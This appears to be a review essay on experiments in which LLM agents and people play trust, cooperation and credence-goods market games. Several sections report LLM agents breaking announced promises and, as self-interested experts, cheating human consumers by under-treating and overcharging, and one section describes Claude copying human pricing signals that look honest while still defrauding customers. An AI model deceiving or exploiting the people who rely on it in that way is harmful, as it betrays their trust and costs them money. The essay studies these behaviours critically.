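Agents that can talk might build trust by saying what they will do and then doing it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Lie* with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended action to the group, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

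All three models broke promises often in some games and seldom in others. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who put in the least effort, but broke them 62% of the time in a game where one member had to volunteer to take a loss for the group. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. These plans are text the model generated, so they may not show what caused the choice.

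The most informative game was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but each gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A lone Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and never closed. When the others announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama tended to order it too, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing everyone else, made its losses worse.

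These results are nearly the opposite of the claim about initial trust. Llama acted as if it trusted strangers, lost money by doing so, and didn't learn from ten rounds of evidence.

Groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude learned to announce their orders truthfully, but they didn't learn to cooperate. In the first round, about 90% of agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meal and ordering it. Everyone kept earning 2, but the agents' trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 because their shared history had made them predictable to one another.

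Agents can also break their word without being selfish. In all-Llama groups, 98% of announcements were false, but the agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost the full payoff of 3.

As in the credence-goods markets, the instructions may have encouraged selfishness, because every agent was told to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". In groups of five, an agent also can't retaliate against one cheat without hurting the other three. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round of Affonso's two-player games, yet groups of Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma. A model's behaviour in one repeated game is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

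### Playing against a copy

Two agents that have never met may run on the same model. This gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, because its counterpart will probably reason its way to the same choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B in 20 rounds of a game about contributing to a common pool. In the two-player version, each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player. A player who contributed one point alone therefore lost 0.2, but if both contributed one, each gained 0.6.

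The researchers told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told some models to put the common good first and others to put their own payoff first, and gave the rest only the rules. Believing that it faced itself changed a model's average contribution by up to about 4 points out of 10. Models told to put their own payoff first mostly contributed more, as the argument about copies predicts, but those told to put the common good first mostly contributed less, which the argument doesn't predict. Among models given only the rules, the average difference was about half a point or less.

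Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and GPT-4o and Claude now usually contributed less when told they were playing a copy of themselves, even when instructed to be selfish. In a third experiment, four real copies of each model played together. Claude contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing copies of itself and instructed to value the common good. Many of the other comparisons weren't statistically significant.

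Some of the differences in the first experiment were already 2–3 points in the opening round, before the players had any history. An agent's beliefs about a stranger's identity can therefore affect whether it cooperates at a first meeting, but these results give no reliable way to predict whether they will make it more or less cooperative.

### Judging strangers by their reputation

Direct reciprocity requires the same two parties to meet again. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition sustains less cooperation between LLM agents when their partners vary. People partly get around this through indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known for helping others. It could also make first encounters less risky when the stranger's reputation is known.

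Such a system needs a norm for deciding who deserves a good reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2026), 21 models judged people in short stories. In each story, someone helped or refused to help another person with a good or bad reputation. The researchers combined names, situations and wordings to produce 43,200 prompts.

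Nearly all the models judged it good to help a person with a good reputation and bad to refuse. They disagreed about how to judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation, and a few also disapproved of helping such a person. Their answers matched one of four norms from the theory of indirect reciprocity or fell between them. Pires and colleagues put these norms into a mathematical model of a human population in which people copy successful strategies and everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

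| Norm | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help someone with a bad reputation | Cooperation in the population model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Image score does poorly because it penalises people who enforce cooperation by refusing to help cheats. They get a bad reputation, and others then stop helping them. Under stern judging, refusing to help a cheat earns a good reputation, so cooperators can do it without being mistaken for cheats.

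Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions have generally moved toward simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which works badly when people form their own opinions and don't share them. If two observers disagree about whether the recipient was good, they also disagree about the person who refused to help, and the disagreements spread. In the version of the model with private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama's norm, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image score, still supported a moderate amount.

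The models in this study only judged others' conduct and never had to give anything up to help anyone. The cooperation rates describe a simulated human population that follows a model's judgments completely. The study therefore shows that most of the models can tell which conduct ought to earn a reward, but not that LLM agents would reward one another for it. The newest models tested date from early 2025. The judgments are also somewhat sensitive to prompting. When Pires and colleagues told a subset of the models to maximize cooperation, their judgments moved toward image score, a norm that ranks well below simple standing and stern judging in the population model when everyone shares the same information.

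## Experiments in which people meet a language-model agent

People who meet an LLM agent for the first time usually trust it less than they would trust another person, but the gap is modest and reverses in some experiments. Their distrust is partly mistaken and partly a good guess about how the agent will behave.

### Five games with ChatGPT

The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues had 3,552 participants, of whom 2,905 played games and 647 only judged afterwards which decisions an AI had made. Each game paired two people, and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of them. That person still received the money, so anyone who took advantage of ChatGPT was taking money from a human. Players got no feedback between games, so every game was a first encounter.

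In this version of the trust game, both players start with 5 units. The sender either keeps everything or passes 2 units, which the experimenter triples, and the receiver can return anything from 0 to 6. The participants also played an ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma and two games that reward matching the partner's choice, a stag hunt and a coordination game. In the stag hunt, both players earn 8 if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone earns only 1. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

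| Decision | When a person decides for the other side | When ChatGPT decides for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Passes money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returns in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
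| Lowest offer accepted (out of 10) | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, although the last is tiny.

In the prisoner's dilemma, someone might defect against ChatGPT because they distrust it or because they expect it to cooperate and want to exploit that. The stag hunt helps to separate these motives, because a player whose partner cooperates earns 8 by cooperating too and only 5 by not cooperating. Someone who cares only about money should cooperate if they think the partner is at least 50% likely to. The lower cooperation with ChatGPT in this game therefore suggests that people doubted it would cooperate.

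Those doubts were wrong in both games, because ChatGPT always cooperated. They were more reasonable in the trust game, where ChatGPT often passed money as the sender but returned little as the receiver. This is one of the few results on how an LLM behaves when someone trusts it. The pattern fits the simple altruist described earlier, who values a stranger's money enough to send some when the experimenter triples it, but not enough to give any back. However, the model is very old and was instructed to pretend to be a person.

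Dvorak and colleagues also let some players personalise the AI that would act for them. These players answered seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT received the answers as a description of the person it should imitate. Personalisation made no measurable difference to how others treated the AI. When players rated how well the AI represented its owner on a scale from 0 to 4, the personalised AI scored 1.94 and the standard one 1.54, so they weren't convinced that even the personalised AI represented a particular person. Earlier experience with ChatGPT didn't reduce the effect either.

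### Repaying a machine's trust

Dvorak and colleagues conclude that reciprocity doesn't seem to explain why people treated ChatGPT differently. Their index of reciprocity was 0.63 towards people and 0.62 towards ChatGPT, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.08). Their index of belief in the other player's kindness was significantly lower for ChatGPT (0.61) than for people (0.66).

Neither index measures motives directly. The kindness index averages three choices: trusting in the trust game, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating in the stag hunt. It could fall because people expected less cooperation from the AI or because they cared less about the other side's payoff. The questionnaire gives some support to both explanations. Players rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), and they reported less concern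 for equality when the AI was deciding (2.99 against 3.26).

The reciprocity index combines the amount returned in the trust game with the lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game, and a higher value of either raises the index. When ChatGPT was deciding, people returned clearly less in the trust game but demanded slightly more in the ultimatum game. These changes partly cancelled out, so the index differed only a little.

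That fall is informative because the comparison resembles the control Cox used for receivers. When ChatGPT took over a sender's decision at random, no person had chosen to trust the receiver, but a person would still benefit from repayment. The simple model of reciprocity predicts that the receiver then keeps everything, unless they think ChatGPT was kind. The model of inequity aversion predicts no change, because the balances are the same.

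When a machine had made the decision, people returned 2.35 instead of 2.55, or about 92% as much. The averages also include cases in which the sender had deliberately handed the decision to ChatGPT, so the comparison is less clean than Cox's. Still, most of what people repaid in this game doesn't seem to have depended on another person's decision to trust them. This fits Kovacs and colleagues' finding that generosity predicts repayment better than reciprocity does. If human trustworthiness comes mainly from generosity and fair-mindedness, an LLM agent might match it without anything like reciprocity.

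### Human customers of an LLM expert

In the credence-goods market, Erlei replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recruited about 200 new consumers for each of three versions. Erlei instructed Claude to maximise its own payoff. Consumers knew that all four experts were LLMs and that each expert's earnings would go to a human.

Without a rule to protect them, 44–50% of consumers entered when the experts were LLMs, compared with 66% when the experts were human. With liability, 77–78% entered with either kind of expert. People therefore avoided the LLM only when it could leave their problem unsolved, which suggests that they distrusted it rather than disliked dealing with an AI in general.

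The three versions of Claude had different prompts. One prompt contained only the instructions, and the other two also contained 300 examples, one from the AI market and the other from the human market. Erlei calls these versions "trained", but the model itself didn't change.

In the table below, the chance of honesty needed comes from the same formula as before. The entry rates for the first two rows with verifiability aren't in the paper's text but follow from the experts' reported earnings. The last column shows what an entrant earned on average. Staying out earned 1.6.

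| Rule | Examples in Claude's prompt | Low and high price | Honesty needed | Consumers who entered | Earned by entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 and 5 | 27% | 44% | 0 |
| None | AI market | 4 and 7 | 55% | 50% | −2 |
| None | Human market | 3 and 7 | 51% | 47% | −2 |
| Verifiability | None | 4 and 7 | 17% | 51% | 1 |
| Verifiability | AI market | 4 and 4 | 12% | 53% | 1 |
| Verifiability | Human market | 4 and 8 | 20% | 67% | 1 |

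High prices can't explain why fewer people entered the market with no rule. The version of Claude without examples charged 3 and 5, which required less trust than any of the three most common price pairs among human experts, yet it attracted the fewest consumers. Those who stayed out were right to, because Claude gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Consumers entered about as often as a separate group whom Erlei told that the LLM was maximising its owner's payoff, so many of them may have assumed this without being told.

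Efficiency, the share of the maximum possible income that the market achieved, fell from 61% with human experts to 37–38% with Claude. Most of the loss came from Claude's cheating rather than consumers' distrust. If 66% of consumers had entered and Claude had still cheated, efficiency would have been only about 42%. If Claude had treated everyone properly and only 44% had entered, it would have been about 59%. The 42% and 59% figures are calculated from the market's payoffs and are not results from the paper.

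According to Erlei's regressions, the LLM's owners earned 1.2 more per market than human experts when Claude had no examples, and 5.3 to 6.0 more when it had them. Consumers lost between 4.5 and 8.9. An owner who cares only about money would therefore choose the LLM, even though it drives customers away and makes the market as a whole poorer.

### An honest signal from a dishonest expert

Without liability, Claude attracted as many consumers as human experts did in only one condition, which combined verifiability with examples from the human market in Claude's prompt. There it charged 4 and 8, and 67% of consumers entered, compared with 66% for human experts.

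Without the examples, Claude charged 4 and 7. The only change was to raise the price of the expensive treatment by 1, but this made the two markups equal. Consumers who take equal markups as a sign of honesty should expect to earn 4 on average. That inference was reasonable in the human market, where equal markups were common and most experts were honest.

Claude gave everyone the cheap treatment. Consumers who entered earned 1 on average, but would have earned 1.6 by staying out. Efficiency was 43%, compared with 65% for human experts.

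This could happen because each example listed the prices a human consumer had seen and the expert the consumer chose, but not how the expert had treated anyone. Claude therefore had evidence about which prices attract people but none about the honesty that made those prices attractive, so it copied the pricing but not the honest behaviour.

The prices are a more likely explanation than consumers' knowledge that this version had data from human markets. That knowledge may have reassured them, but it had no effect when there was no rule or when experts were liable.

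Human buyers judge strangers in ways that developed among people, and an agent can learn to seem trustworthy to them without being any more trustworthy. An agent with more data about what customers respond to could presumably do this better than Claude did here.

### Telling people that their partner is an AI

In some conditions of the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Their partners secretly handed 41% of decisions to ChatGPT. Players generally expected this, but still behaved as they did towards people. Their score on an index combining all the games was 0.71, compared with 0.69 when they knew they faced a human and 0.65 when they knew they faced an AI. If players had adjusted their behaviour in proportion to the chance of facing ChatGPT, the score would have been about 0.67.

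So players behaved differently when they knew their partner was an AI, but the mere possibility of an AI partner had little effect. This may be partly due to the design. When the AI's involvement was open, each player made two decisions side by side, one for a human and one for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to choose differently. When it was hidden, each player made only one decision. But the side-by-side format can't be the whole explanation, because Erlei's consumers in the human–AI market faced only LLM experts and were still less willing to enter.

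People also had trouble telling ChatGPT's choices from a human's. The 647 judges saw pairs of decisions, one from a human and one from ChatGPT, and did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they could also read the reasons given for each decision, they did better than chance in every game except the coordination game.

Disclosure also had an effect in a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform, described in *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments. A voice chatbot called drivers, and their response rate fell by 11% when it identified itself as an AI at the start of the call. Giving the chatbot a more human manner, with filler sounds in its speech, made the drop smaller.

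Disclosing the use of AI can also attract people. In another field experiment in the survey, a technology recruiter told applicants that an AI would evaluate them. This raised women's completion rate by about 30 percentage points relative to men's. The women may have trusted the AI because they expected a human evaluator to be biased. An AI partner therefore seems to put people off when they expect better treatment from a person, and can reassure them when they expect worse.

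Whether disclosure harms the people who receive it depends on how the agent behaves. In the stag hunt, disclosure made players less willing to cooperate with ChatGPT, although cooperating would have earned both sides more. In Erlei's market with no rule, however, consumers who stayed away from the LLM earned more on average than those who entered.

### When a machine lets you down

If people don't think a machine can betray them, betrayal aversion should make them more willing to take a risk on a machine than on a person. Delle Foglie and colleagues found this pattern when the machine made each choice as often as people did. While players decided whether to trust, software that read their facial expressions also detected more anger towards human receivers than towards the machine.

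*Till Tech Do Us Part* reports a similar result from an experimental financial market, where the risk of betrayal was the same whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to the human adviser but had no effect on delegation to the algorithm. Avoiding the human's advice reduced people's later earnings by 20%.

Not every study finds betrayal aversion, even between people. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* compared trust games with lotteries that people thought equally likely to pay off. In two laboratory studies with 841 participants, people were more willing to take the risk when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on a lottery. The people in Xie and colleagues' benchmark showed the same preference.

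One possible reason is that people feel uneasy about showing someone distrust, even when they doubt that person will repay them. They wouldn't feel this unease with an LLM agent if they think there is nobody to offend, which could lower their trust in it even if they expect it to behave exactly as a human would. When the agent acts for a person, some of the unease may remain, because refusing to trust the agent also denies that person a chance to gain.

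### Distrust and exploitation

Low cooperation with an AI doesn't always mean that people distrust it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025), 402 participants made choices in a prisoner's dilemma and predicted their partner's choices. They cooperated 52% of the time with partners labelled human and 49% with partners labelled AI, which isn't a significant difference.

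Participants' predictions of their partner's choice showed a larger difference in motive. Of those who defected against a human, 29.5% expected the human to cooperate, so they were knowingly exploiting their partner. Of those who defected against an AI, 40.6% expected it to cooperate. As a share of all choices, exploitation rose from about 14% against humans to 21% against the AI. Defection out of suspicion, by people who expected their partner to defect, fell from about 34% to 30% but was still more common than exploitation.

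In an older set of nine experiments, *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) also found that people cooperate less with AI agents than with humans. The paper describes people as keen to exploit a benevolent AI. If people see an agent's kindness as an opportunity, making agents kinder may not win their cooperation, and a more trusting agent could lose more.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, tested the effect of how a partner is labelled alone. Thirty young adults each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemma games for real money. They believed one partner was a human, one a program following fixed rules and one an LLM, but GPT-4 Turbo made the choices in all three games. Participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the supposed LLM.

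The evidence for an advantage from the human label is weak, because the sample is small and the difference came from the 15 men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed human. Judging from the overall averages, the 15 women cooperated about 50% of the time with the supposed human, less than their 53% with the supposed rule-based program. GPT-4 Turbo also responded to what each player did, so a slight difference in the early rounds could have grown over the game, and the 50-round average tells us little about how players treated a partner they had just met.

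Participants nevertheless distinguished between the two kinds of machine. When asked which they had punished or rewarded more often, 86.7% named the LLM rather than the rule-based program. This suggests they responded to the LLM more as they would to a person, though it doesn't prove they thought it had intentions. If they did respond this way, people may feel betrayed by an LLM even though they don't by simpler algorithms.

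### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears when we separate what people expect the machine to do from how they feel about betrayal. Delle Foglie and colleagues made the machine copy human choices, so people had no reason to think it less honest than a person. In the studies by Erlei and by Dvorak and colleagues, people had to guess what the LLM would do, and they seem to have guessed that it would treat them worse than a person would.

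The same person can show both effects. Suppose someone needs at least a 40% chance of fair treatment before relying on a human, but only 30% before relying on a machine, because being cheated by a machine bothers them less. If they think half of people are honest but only a quarter of LLMs are, they will trust the human and avoid the LLM. If they are then told that the LLM behaves exactly as people do, they will trust it at least as readily as they trust the human.

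These beliefs also vary with the game. Schneier (2026), in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes the abstract of an experiment on a multi-player game in which the theoretical solution is to choose zero. People who chose zero against LLMs said they expected the LLMs to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit, and found that people's cooperation depended on which kind they faced. Trust in an AI thus depends partly on what people think it was built to do. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an experiment with 1,152 participants, found that people cooperated with LLM agents given a fair-minded persona about as much as they did with humans.

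The experiments also differ in whether a person gains from the machine's choices. An altruist has no reason to be generous to a program whose winnings go to nobody. In the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and by Erlei, a human received the LLM's earnings, so concern for others' payoffs should have applied to both human and LLM partners. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, nobody received the LLM's points, yet the gap in cooperation was 6 percentage points, close to the 7 in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ too much for this comparison to show that the beneficiary doesn't matter. But the gap remains even when a human benefits, perhaps because people easily forget the person behind the agent.

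The owner also affects whether people see a bad outcome as a betrayal. When a partner's decision passed to ChatGPT at random, nobody had chosen to cheat the player. If an owner knowingly sends out an agent that defrauds customers, they have someone to blame. Studies that find no betrayal aversion towards algorithms may therefore be a poor guide to how people will react to an agent that openly works for a company.

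People's beliefs about LLMs have probably changed since these experiments too. Only about half of Dvorak and colleagues' participants had ever used ChatGPT. In a more recent experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, and cooperation was high. But the players could chat with the model before they chose and met it again in later rounds, so the result can't show how much they would have trusted it if they had met it only once and couldn't chat.

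## Giving agents social preferences by instruction

The simplest way to change how an agent treats others is to change its instructions. In both studies of the expert market, adding one sentence to the prompt made many of the cheating experts mostly honest. But the sentence told them to aim for a particular outcome rather than to repay trust, and some of the honest experts lost money.

### One sentence in the prompt

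In both studies, some experts had an objective prompt that took the consumer's payoff into account. Inequity-averse experts were told "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", where Player B is the consumer. Efficiency-loving experts were told "Your only objective is to maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B". The rest of the prompt, including the advice to find a strategy, was the same as for selfish experts.

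John Horton had tried similar sentences on GPT-3 models that had to choose between two ways of dividing money. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) reports that the sentences had the expected effects on newer versions of GPT-3 but none on older ones.

Telling an agent to care "only" about fairness or the total gives it more extreme preferences than those in economists' models. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse player still wants money but gives some of it up for equality. An agent that cares only about fairness has no reason to prefer $4 each to $2 each, and one that cares only about the total is indifferent to the price the consumer pays. This indifference explains much of what went wrong.

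### Honesty in a single encounter

Erlei found that both instructions made Claude 3.5 Sonnet experts mostly honest when there was no rule. Under the other rules, the results depended on the instruction:

| Rule | Experts told to care about fairness | Experts told to maximise the total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly honest | Mostly honest |
| Verifiability | Under-treated half of big problems | Honest |
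| Liability | Charged the honest price 98% of the time | Overcharged 92% of the time |

With no rule, both the efficiency-loving and the inequity-averse experts were more honest than the human experts in the same study. Only the efficiency-loving experts were more honest than the humans under verifiability, and only the inequity-averse experts were under liability.

The overcharging is consistent with the instruction because it leaves the total payoff unchanged, but it hurt consumers. Under liability, the four consumers in a market earned 8.64 between them from efficiency-loving experts, who were instructed to value everyone's payoff, compared with 12 from self-interested experts and 15.68 from inequity-averse ones.

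The same sentence led GPT-5.1 to favour the consumer. In Erlei and Meub's one-shot markets with liability, its efficiency-loving experts posted prices of 2 and 6, while its self-interested experts charged a flat 8. Claude and GPT-5.1 both followed the instruction, but it doesn't specify how to divide the money, so an owner who wants customers to get a good deal has to say so separately.

Claude's inequity-averse experts may under-treat because of the prices they set. Under verifiability, they charged about 5 for either treatment. At that price, treating a big problem properly leaves the expert with −1 and the consumer with 5, a gap of 6. Under-treating it leaves the expert with 3 and the consumer with −5, a gap of 8. Neither outcome is close to fair, so the instruction gives only weak guidance. With no rule, the experts charged 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one, so treating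 a big problem properly gave each side 2.

Without liability, Claude's experts attracted no customers despite this honesty, because consumers saw the prices but not the experts' objective. Erlei points out that the market could have been much more efficient if consumers had had "some initial trust" in the experts' intentions. The instructions made experts more likely to repay trust but didn't lead consumers to trust them, and neither study tried giving consumers their own instruction.

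### Sixteen rounds with honest experts

In Erlei and Meub's 16-round markets, nearly all consumers entered, so the experts' honesty could now affect the outcome. With no rule, default and self-interested GPT-5.1 experts under-treated 87–100% of big problems. Experts given one of the two social objectives under-treated 2–6%.

The table gives averages per round. Total income could be at most 24 on average.

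| Objective | Rule | Consumers can recognise experts | Big problems under-treated | Small problems over-treated | Average price paid | Each expert earned | Each consumer earned | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | None | No | 2% | 26% | 4.4 | −0.01 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Fairness | None | Yes | 5% | 25% | 5.3 | 0.93 | 4.4 | 21.4 |
| Total payoff | None | No | 6% | 9% | 3.4 | −0.82 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
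| Total payoff | None | Yes | 3% | 32% | 3.4 | −1.06 | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| Fairness | Verifiability | No | 0% | 39% | 5.8 | 0.85 | 4.0 | 19.6 |
| Fairness | Verifiability | Yes | 2% | 30% | 5.8 | 1.15 | 4.1 | 21.0 |
| Total payoff | Verifiability | No | 3% | 7% | 4.3 | 0.31 | 5.6 | 23.5 |
| Total payoff | Verifiability | Yes | 13% | 7% | 4.2 | 0.37 | 4.9 | 21.2 |

With no rule, these markets achieved 85–89% of the possible gain from trade. Uneven draws of big and small problems distorted incomes much less here than in the markets with dishonest experts. If we recalculate incomes from the reported rates of entry and treatment, assuming half of all problems are small, every figure changes by less than 1.

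The same calculation gave incomes of 12 to 17 for the human markets and 10 to 13 for default and self-interested agents. One sentence of instruction therefore nearly doubled the income of the agents' markets, raising it well above that of the human markets. It also made behaviour very uniform. GPT-5.1 experts under-treated big problems almost always or almost never, depending on the objective, whereas human experts under-treated between a third and three-quarters of them, depending on the condition.

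Over-treatment was the main type of fraud that remained. Erlei and Meub link it to the inequity-averse experts trying to narrow the gap between their own payoff and the consumer's. At typical prices of 4 and 6.7 under verifiability, treating a small problem honestly leaves the expert with 2 and the consumer with 6. Over-treating it leaves the expert with 0.7 and the consumer with 3.3, so both are worse off but the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.6. An expert who also valued money, as in the Fehr–Schmidt model, would over-treat only if α, the dislike of having less than the consumer, were above about 0.9.

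This can't be the whole explanation. When there was no rule and experts were anonymous, their two prices were only about 1 apart, and over-treating would have widened the gap, but they still over-treated 26% of small problems. The efficiency-loving experts' over-treatment is even harder to justify, since each case lowers the total payoff by 4. They over-treated almost a third of small problems when there was no rule and consumers could recognise them. The instruction reliably stopped the worst fraud, but the experts were not carefully optimising the objective they were given.

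### Who pays for the honesty

With no rule, the four efficiency-loving experts together lost about $60 over 16 rounds, while the four consumers gained about $405. An efficiency-loving expert has a reason to set very low prices, because a price cut that attracts a consumer does not reduce the total payoff. A properly treated consumer adds 6 to that total on average, compared with 1.6 for one who stays out.

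Low posted prices explain only part of the loss. Experts with customers posted an average low price of about 2.9 and an average high price of about 5, which would roughly cover an honest expert's costs. But consumers paid only 3.4 on average, so at most about 28% of them paid the high price, while more than half received the expensive treatment. So experts often gave the expensive treatment but charged the low price, losing about 3 each time. This is an inference from the paper's averages, because its measures of fraud include overcharging but not undercharging.

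Verifiability prevents undercharging as well as overcharging. Efficiency-loving experts made a small profit under that rule. Inequity-averse experts also seem to have undercharged when there was no rule, though less often. A concern for equal payoffs can't explain this, because undercharging widened the gap in payoffs. Consumers paid these experts 5.8 on average under verifiability, compared with 4.4 when experts were anonymous and 5.3 when they were recognisable.

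An owner wouldn't keep running an agent that loses money on every customer when switching it off costs nothing. Erlei and Meub conclude that the strategy isn't stable without some way of redistributing income. Until the owner switched it off, the agent could also do some damage, because its prices would draw customers away from honest experts who were trying to cover their costs.

The experts could avoid these losses and still be honest. If each consumer had paid about $1 more per visit, the experts would have roughly broken even and the consumers would still have earned more than 5 per round. The owner could collect this as a subscription, or add an instruction telling the agent to cover its costs. That instruction might weaken the agent's concern for consumers, so it would need testing.

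Under verifiability, inequity-averse experts earned the most, with 0.85 per round when anonymous and 1.15 when recognisable. Default experts earned 0.69 and 0.87, and self-interested experts 0.54 and 0.85. Erlei and Meub suggest that verifiability could therefore give experts a reason to consider consumers' outcomes.

But this comparison is between markets in which all four experts had the same objective, whereas an owner chooses the objective of only one agent. Suppose three fair experts charge 4 and 6.7, and a selfish one charges 3 and 5 and always gives the cheap treatment. GPT-5.1 consumers mostly looked at prices, so the selfish expert might attract all four of them and earn 4 per round, while the fair experts would earn nothing. To show that fairness is profitable, researchers would have to mix objectives within a market and compare the experts' earnings.

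### People facing fair, cooperative and selfish agents

A human partner can take advantage of a generous agent more directly than the simulated consumers could. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* is the published version of the study, which first appeared as the preprint *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

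In each group, the partners were either all people or all GPT-4 agents with the same persona. Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint outcome, while selfish agents aimed for the best outcome for themselves. Fair agents disliked unequal outcomes but put slightly more weight on their own outcome. The prompts didn't tell any agent to cooperate, defect, or keep its promises.

The main results come from the half of the students who knew whether their partners were people or machines. These students cooperated as much with the fair agents as with people, but they cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and with the selfish agents, by about a full one.

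People cooperated less with the cooperative agents despite rating them as more trustworthy than people, so a lack of trust doesn't explain the difference. These agents cooperated almost every time and kept their promises. Participants with cooperative partners were split in their estimates of how often others in their group cooperated. Some expected others to repay the agents' kindness, and some expected others to exploit it. The agents were generous unconditionally, and their good reputation didn't protect them from people who wanted to take advantage of that.

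The fair agents mostly cooperated but sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three personas and found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This isn't a reason to build agents that lie, because the personas differed in many ways besides their promise-breaking, and the researchers say their results are correlational.

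The design also provides limited evidence about first encounters, because all the agents a participant met had the same persona. Although every partner was new, by the tenth round a participant had played nine similar agents and could guess how the next one would behave. The averages therefore reflect how people treat a stranger from a familiar group. First-round choices alone would be better evidence of initial trust.

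### Caring about outcomes is not reciprocity

The preprint claimed that fair agents showed strong reciprocity, which means cooperating even with nothing to gain but withdrawing cooperation from those who don't return it. The published version only hypothesizes that this is why people responded well to fair agents, and says the design can't directly distinguish strong reciprocity from cooperation for future gain.

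An inequity-averse agent can also behave like a conditional cooperator, even though it is only avoiding unequal payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, it gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5β from defecting, so it cooperates when β is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, it gets 0 − 5α from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects.

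An agent that maximises the total payoff always cooperates in this game, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. The cooperative persona behaved roughly this way. Human annotators who read the fair agents' reasoning found that the agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or inequality, which fits inequity aversion better than retaliation.

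The market prompts aren't instructions to reciprocate either. Such an instruction would be something like "treat the other player as kindly as they have treated you". Neither objective in the market studies refers to how the consumer has behaved, so an expert that follows either one perfectly should treat a friendly consumer and a hostile one alike if the payoffs are the same.

Telling an agent to be fair probably protects strangers better than telling it to reciprocate. A consumer who just pays the posted price, for example, gives the expert little kindness to return. Reciprocity is more useful for protecting the agent, because it gives the agent a reason to stop helping someone who keeps exploiting it.

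A few experiments have come closer to instructing agents to reciprocate. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader" and had it play a one-shot dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents in altruistic and cooperative roles gave and cooperated the most, those in competitive and selfish roles the least, and those in a control role fell in between. In the repeated game, the altruistic and cooperative agents also responded to the opponent's moves. An agent that only wanted to raise the total payoff would have no reason to do this unless it was trying to influence later rounds.

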